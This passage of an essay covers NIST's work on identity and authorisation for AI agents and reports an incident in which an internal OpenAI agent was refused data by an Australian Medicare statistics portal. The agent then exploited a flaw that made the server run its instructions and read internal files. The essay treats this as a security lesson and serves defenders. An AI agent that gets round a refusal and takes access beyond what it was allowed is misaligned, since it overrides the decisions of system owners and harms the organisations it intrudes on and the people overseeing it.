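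NIST has spent much of 2026 on this problem. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked the public how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and whether an agent's permission to combine several sources of data entitles its user to see the combination. The payroll example, where a name alone revealed who earned most, shows why the second question matters.

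*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, August 2026) draws on comments from more than 600 organisations and people. It describes habits that security staff have fought for decades. People share their passwords with agents. They also give agents keys, often in unprotected files, that never expire and work for anyone who holds them. Developers run agents under their own accounts on their own laptops, so the agents can do anything the developers can.

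NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that runs it. The calendar's log would then show that Owen's agent deleted the appointment on Owen's authority. The agent's tokens should be short-lived, limited in scope and, where possible, tied to a secret that the agent must prove it holds, so that a copied token is useless without the secret. In September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

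*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three colleagues (27 October 2026), sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). Under these principles, an agent should be traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. People should step in when the stakes are high, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of what it did.

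Preventing a confused deputy depends on separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try. A model will sometimes decide badly, so predictable code should decide whether to allow an action. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy takes this separation together with least privilege and proper delegation, and that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

Giving an agent its own identity doesn't solve the problem by itself. Copilot could still have leaked the files during EchoLeak with a perfect identity, because it was the right agent with the right permissions. The identity would have made the log clearer afterwards. NIST also accepts that current technology doesn't meet all ten principles, and it plans laboratory demonstrations followed by a practical guide.

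NIST's February paper left out agents from untrusted outside sources. It has since widened the project to cover consumers' agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). But an organisation that runs a public website must also deal with unregistered agents.

### An agent that got past a refusal

NIST warned in an August post that even an agent with strictly limited permissions might exploit a flaw to get more. An OpenAI agent had already done something similar in June, though the public didn't learn of it until September.

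Early on 19 June 2026, eastern Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was using internally was researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

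Officials say an OpenAI agent asked an Australian health portal for information, was denied, and then found a way round the refusal, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met clear barriers and didn't accept being told no, according to a Reuters report relayed by bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026).

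OpenAI described the method in general terms in an email to Services Australia, which runs the portal. The model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or had kept its access. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the portal held only aggregated statistics. Both statements are provisional because the government was still investigating when he spoke.

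The portal's server was itself a confused deputy. The visitor wasn't allowed to read the settings, but the server was, and the visitor got the server to read them. Two precautions would have helped: running the public reporting page under an account that could read only the published figures, and keeping everything else on another machine. These precautions also stop human intruders, who have used flaws of this kind for decades. Limiting login attempts wouldn't have helped, because the agent never tried to log in.

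A refusal now achieves less than it used to. Most people whom a statistics website turns away give up because they are bored, lack the skill to get around the gate, or don't want to break the law for a table of medical spending. Gates for human visitors benefit from this, though nobody planned it. This agent had the skill, and apparently nothing in its task or its safeguards made it stop when it was refused. Small websites that no skilled attacker would have bothered with are therefore no longer protected by being uninteresting.

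Refusing all agents would be a poor solution because many people use them to look up public statistics. Officials said that the same model's visits to three other government websites involved only authorised access to public information. A label identifying an agent and its operator would help an agency know whom to call, but an agent that gets round a refusal might also be unlabelled, so a public page has to be safe whoever requests it.

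An authorisation gate also needs someone monitoring it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach. A simple alarm could catch a pattern such as a burst of refused requests at four in the morning followed by a successful request for a settings file. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), who co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest, complains that official guidance on rogue agents doesn't protect the organisations whose systems those agents access.

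Services Australia found out only because OpenAI told it, 83 days after the event. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent. OpenAI had the agent's records and could have stopped it at any moment, so it was much better placed than the portal's owners to notice that the agent had gone too far.
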